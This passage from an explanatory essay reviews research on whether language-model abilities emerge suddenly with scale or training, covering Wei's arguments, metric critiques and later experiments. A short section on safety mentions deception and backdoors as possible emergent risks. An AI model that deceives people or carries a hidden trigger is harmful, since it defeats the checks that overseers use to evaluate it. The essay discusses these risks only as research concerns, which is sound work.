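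Wei and colleagues found something like this in LaMDA. On the three classification tasks, the loss fell for both the right and the wrong options, because larger models gave fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1. The two curves separated only at the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. So for these tasks, the falling loss is poor evidence that small models were gradually learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

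A score can also stay flat because it averages opposite trends. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when MMLU's questions were grouped into ten sets, easy and hard questions followed opposing trends below the threshold and cancelled out. The flat average would then be accurate but would hide changes in the model's performance.

### Wei's replies of May 2023

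Wei answered the objections, including the one about scoring, in the post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei grants that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric but holds that exact match is often what people want. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei thinks partial credit for 37 would be unhelpful and its amount would be arbitrary, even though 37 may be closer than −2.591.

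Wei is right about the arbitrariness. If each digit is a token, edit distance treats 37 and 98 as equally good attempts at 38. But this reply is a better argument that the jump matters than that it is sharp. Users want correct answers, so it matters that exact match went from 3% to 77%, but the underlying ability could still have improved steadily. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares this to an athlete in training, whose jumping height grows gradually while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

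The stronger part of Wei's reply concerns prediction. Wei said a smooth metric would be "very significant" if it let researchers forecast the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Wei had in mind an experiment that would measure loss and accuracy in small models, extrapolate the loss to a large one, and convert that into accuracy. This was a fair challenge in 2023, and researchers later took it up in experiments. Barak gives a reason to expect such forecasting to be difficult. The $p^k$ formula requires knowing the parts of a task, and nobody knows how to split many real tasks into parts before solving them.

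The researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) were similarly divided. Koyejo called the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the Stanford paper doesn't explain which metric will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that jumps still appear in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics.

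One of Wei's points, like Tamkin's, is about sharpness itself. Wei notes that the loss for transliteration still has a large kink, and that the loss for modified arithmetic is only slightly smoother than the error rate. These are the strongest cases in the post, though both come from a single model family.

Another objection was that the plots use a logarithmic axis for scale and would look smooth on a linear one. Wei redrew the arithmetic plot with a linear axis and still saw the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, which answers the objection as stated. However, on a linear axis that ends at 175 billion parameters, all the GPT-3 models up to 6.7 billion fall in the first 4% of the width, so the long flat stretch nearly disappears even if the spike remains. Wei defends the logarithmic axis on the grounds that developers increase model size by factors (PaLM's three sizes increase about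 eightfold at each step), which seems a good enough reason.

Wei also considered putting performance on a logarithmic scale, and reported that the curve kept its shape. But Wei plotted the error rate, since accuracy is often zero and zero has no logarithm. When accuracy rises a hundredfold, from 0.03% to 3%, the error rate falls only from 99.97% to 97%. Such gains are visible in a plot of the logarithm of accuracy, which requires enough test questions to avoid zeros. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made that plot, and it showed steady improvement.

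Wei answered the complaint about too few model sizes by saying that the flat points would not predict the rise even if every size were filled in. The same finding weakens this answer for arithmetic, where the points were flat partly because the tests were too short to detect rare successes. The answer holds up better for multiple-choice tests, where a model can stay at 25% however many questions it is asked.

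### Curves that fall before they rise

Wei ends the post with two kinds of evidence meant to hold under any metric. One is the U-shaped curve, in which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), a study Wei worked on, examined eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. With sufficiently large models, performance turned upwards on six of the eleven. Wei also points to GPT-4, which reversed a decline on Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was worth taking regardless of its outcome. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's own report, cautions that GPT-4 may not belong to the same series as the models before it.

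The simple scoring argument can't explain these curves. When $p$ rises, $p^k$ rises too, so harsh scoring can't turn steady improvement into a decline. The curves are also good evidence of unpredictability, since the trend among small models is the opposite of what larger models do. They are weaker evidence of sharpness, because a task may contain an easier distractor task, which mid-sized models learn first and larger ones learn to ignore, and both steps could be gradual. The curves also depend on the prompt. With a single worked example, all the inverse-scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat.

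Wei's other example is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei thinks hurts small models because they can't sustain a long chain of reasoning and confuse themselves. This explanation is probably right, but it doesn't require a sudden change in ability. A ten-step chain succeeds 11% of the time if each step is 80% reliable, and 60% of the time if each step is 95% reliable. If answering directly works 18% of the time throughout, the technique goes from harmful to helpful while the reliability of each step improves gradually. That shift is real and matters to anyone who uses the technique, but it is better evidence that large models have an ability small ones lack than that the ability appears suddenly.

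### One loss, many tasks

In a later post, *Some intuitions about large language models*, Wei gives a version of Ganguli and colleagues' argument that smooth loss and sudden abilities can coexist. Predicting the next word forces a model to learn an enormous number of tasks at once, including grammar, facts, translation and sums. The overall loss is a weighted average of the losses on all of them:

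$$L_{\text{overall}} = w_1 L_{\text{grammar}} + w_2 L_{\text{sentiment}} + \dots + w_n L_{\text{maths}}$$

In Wei's illustration, each weight is $10^{-10}$. When the overall loss falls from 4 to 3, the tasks don't all have to improve by the same amount. Grammar may already have been perfect, while mathematics improves a lot.

This doesn't show that jumps occur or address the scoring argument, which concerns the loss on a single task. In the earlier LaMDA check, the loss on each task fell before its score moved. The post also repeats that further scaling "can be expected" to bring more abilities, again a firmer claim than the revised paper makes.

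In the 2024 talk *Intuitions on language models*, Wei gave the same account in terms of accuracy, saying that if overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the tasks probably don't all improve equally. In the talk's example, OpenAI models are asked to translate an English sentence into Spanish. The two small ones, ada and babbage, repeat the English, and the larger curie translates it. The outputs differ in kind, but they show only each model's most probable response. The probability of translating could have risen steadily from ada to curie until it exceeded the probability of copying.

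The latest slides in which Wei uses the term are for the lecture *Scaling paradigms for large language models*. They are undated, but they cite OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of its reasoning model o1. In them, Wei labels a curve for hard tasks, which stays low and then climbs, "Emergent abilities / phase transition". Wei gave a talk with the same title as the lecture in April 2025, but its abstract on the AI Accelerator Institute's site does not mention emergence. The 19 titles from 2025 in *Thoughts*, Wei's list of short posts, do not mention it either.

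In 2025, Wei gave a different explanation for why abilities arrive unevenly. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) proposes that how easy it is to train AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to check, so progress should come first in areas such as competition mathematics and code with good tests. Wei presented the idea again in a Stanford AI Club talk, which Kim posted that October (*Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, 2025). Unlike the 2022 paper, this explanation predicts the order in which abilities should arrive, but it leaves open whether any one of them will arrive suddenly.

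## How has the paper been used, and what have later experiments found?

By 2024, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* was the most-cited paper on sudden jumps in what language models can do, according to an explainer for policymakers from CSET, a technology-policy think tank at Georgetown University. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, cites the paper for the claim that performance on many tasks can change abruptly "across model scales and across training".

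Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, while most later experiments follow one model through its training, using copies saved along the way (checkpoints). A jump between model sizes doesn't guarantee a jump during training, or vice versa.

In public debate, the idea has been described less accurately. CSET quotes a *60 Minutes* voiceover saying that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", but no scientific definition of emergence has ever included self-teaching. The House Science Committee made the opposite error when it wrote that the emergence paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" as a result of the Stanford paper. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who wrote the Stanford paper, had explicitly left open the possibility of emergent abilities.

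CSET attributes part of the confusion to an older meaning of "emergence". In the study of complex systems, a system shows emergence if it is hard to understand from its parts, like an ant colony. Everything a neural network learns is emergent in this sense, because developers design only the network's simple structure and the training procedure. Someone who confuses the two meanings can mistake an ordinary fact about neural networks for evidence of sudden jumps.

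### Why safety researchers took it up

In a short passage on emergent risks, Wei and colleagues reasoned that because abilities had appeared that nobody deliberately put into training, harmful behaviour could too. Their examples of possible future risks include inadvertent deception and backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker can trigger.

Barez and colleagues argue that if a small increase in scale or training time can produce a dangerous ability, then tests on a smaller or half-trained model offer little assurance about the finished one. CSET gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws.

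The passage lists risks that change with scale but includes no example of a harm that appeared this way. Larger models memorise more of their training data. Their social bias grew on one benchmark when the context was ambiguous, but they improved on a test of gender bias. They could also produce more toxic text, though prompts with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour reduced it. The only abrupt change in the list is an improvement in Gopher's score on TruthfulQA. Wei and colleagues say that such risks matter whether or not they meet the definition, which is fair, but the case for *emergent* risks then depends on an analogy with abilities.

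Abilities can also surprise people without appearing suddenly. CSET points out that people can't forecast an ability they haven't thought to measure, and that a dangerous one could grow slowly without anyone noticing. Forecasts of abilities that people do measure have a mixed record. In forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, participants in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, though their forecasts for 2023 were much better.

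### Loss instead of size

Wei and colleagues had plotted the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The plot looked much like the one against compute, because perplexity and compute were correlated in those models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) separated loss from compute by training models of different sizes on different amounts of text from one corpus. Their three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion.

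Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and grade-school math problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

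A threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. With the amount of training text fixed, loss follows

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. If an ability appears below a loss of $\eta$, it appears in models larger than $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$. The new definition improves on the old one as an account of presence, since it allows a small model with more training text to have an ability that a larger one lacks.

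The threshold on the two exams remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. The Brier score began to improve before the threshold, but until then it was no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. Learning the multiple-choice format probably isn't the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start.

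Still, scores rise gradually after the bend they found in the curve. The evidence for the bend comes from checkpoints of only three training runs, because the 28 smaller models stayed near chance on all four tasks. The math problems had only exact-match scores, so the scoring method could still explain the bend there.

The threshold is useful for prediction only after some model has crossed it, because its value isn't known before that. Scaling laws can then forecast when the next model will cross it. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to one corpus and one tokenizer. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later work found that the match between loss and ability holds across different architectures and even different tokenizers, provided that the training data stay the same.

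### Many runs instead of one

Scaling curves usually have one training run per model size, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on the training seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured that effect in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers, the network design behind most language models, with 200 seeds for each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the 40-digit numbers and one that mostly couldn't.

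As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped. This can mislead researchers who train only one model at each size. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see a clean jump from failure to success about 71% of the time. About a quarter of the time, they will see a model succeed and a larger one fail.

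One change was sudden. The group of successful runs appeared once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which suggests that a model needs a minimum size to learn the task at all. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The two groups also appeared under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token of each answer. These results support sharpness within a single run but weaken the case for it in the average over runs. They also weaken claims that an ability is "not present" in a small model, since it may be missing only from the particular run that was trained.

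Repeating this with full-sized language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times and trained each version on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's versions split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more, while all versions of the larger model scored around chance or better. The split also appeared in the loss on the questions.

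A score near zero, far below chance, means the model wasn't producing valid answers. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether the model learns the answer format. Randomising the top of a trained model is also only a rough substitute for training from scratch.

Larger models didn't always do better, either. In an experiment on turning statements into questions, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

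### Jumps during a training run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied when a training run acquires an ability. It used Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks were simple, such as finishing a repeated list of numbers or working out whether a sentence should end in "John" or "Mary".

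The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied from seed to seed, and in some small models the rise never happened. Larger models showed it earlier on average.

This connects the two kinds of jump. If all runs stop after the same number of steps, and larger models tend to acquire an ability sooner, then the share of models that have it at the end will rise with model size, as Zhao and colleagues found.

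Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause of the jumps in the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. They took the checkpoint just before a jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after it. With everything else unchanged, this recovered most of the improvement. In the repeated list, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy.

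This is good evidence that the attention patterns were the missing piece. But the ability appeared only one checkpoint early. The patterns also came from a model that already had the ability, so the method can't reveal an ability before any model has acquired it.

Experiments on artificial puzzles suggest why such patterns take so long to learn. Models spent more of their training making no progress when the inputs were longer. Biasing their attention towards the right pattern removed the delay. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is a separate chance to learn the pattern.

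The jumps are strong evidence of sharp improvement within a training run, because each answer was a single token, so all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't have produced them. However, a plot of probability, like one of accuracy, hides early gains that a plot of loss would show. Each test also used a single prompt, and the jumps came at different times for different prompts on the same task, so the average over a whole benchmark would rise more smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire harder abilities in the same way.

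### Skills arrive in a similar order

Abilities can emerge at random times and still appear in a fairly stable order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks during the training of ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

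Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the right verb form and capital letters. Models usually learned the combined task no earlier than any of its parts (54 of 76 cases), but in the other 22 cases they learned it before at least one part.

The agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined arrival by a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. They also placed all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end, so part of the correlation may only show that the same tasks are hard for different models.

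They could also predict the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84. But they computed those representations from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method only works if the model can already do the task at least sometimes.

On unpredictability, the study gives a rough order in which abilities appear during training, but not when each one will appear. This order is over training time, not model size. Liu and colleagues deliberately did not test sharpness.

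### From single tokens to whole answers

Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, return to models of different sizes. They measured how often the correct next token was the model's first choice, or among its top $k$ choices, in 24 models from four families. For small $k$, this share $R_k$ followed a smooth law:

$$-\log R_k \propto S^{-\alpha},$$

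where $S$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. With $R_k$ in the Stanford paper's exact-match formula, the chance of getting $n$ tokens in a row right is

$$R_k^{\,n} \approx e^{-C n S^{-\alpha}}$$

for some constant $C$. This gives an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then rising. Yue and colleagues found that it fitted the models' success on runs of tokens in their test texts, and they conclude that emergence is a predictable effect of smooth progress on single tokens.

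The curve has the right shape but is far too shallow to explain the best-known jump, in which GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest sizes. Matching that rise would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.93, but the fitted $\alpha$ for a model's first choice is below 0.1. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the formula gives a rise to only about 14%.

When model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, a longer answer (a larger $n$) shifts the curve towards larger models but doesn't make the rise steeper, although Yue and colleagues say it sharpens the transition. The shift can bring the flat stretch into view, but it doesn't close the gap. The most likely explanation is that models improve much faster on the digits of a sum than on the average token of ordinary text. Forecasting the jump would require a law fitted to the task itself.

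### How often do tasks improve smoothly?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related task performance to loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit the simple formula used to forecast performance from loss. The other 28 were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat and then improved abruptly.

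This figure is relevant to unpredictability, but it doesn't measure how often forecasts fail, because Lourie and colleagues classified existing curves by shape rather than predicting the scores of new models. Not all of the 28 irregular tasks are emergent, since only the last of those patterns resembles what Wei and colleagues described.

Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but improved cleanly in another that used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training corpus seemed better for a task. This limits how far the loss thresholds of Du and colleagues apply to other groups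 of models.

Barez and colleagues describe a more direct attempt at forecasting, by Snell and others in 2024. Finetuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models. Snell and others measured how this shift depends on the amount of finetuning data and used it to estimate where the ability would appear without finetuning. Using only small models, they could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Wei wrote in 2023 that some abilities could not be predicted even from models trained with half the compute, but this is no longer true for the tasks that Snell and others forecast successfully.
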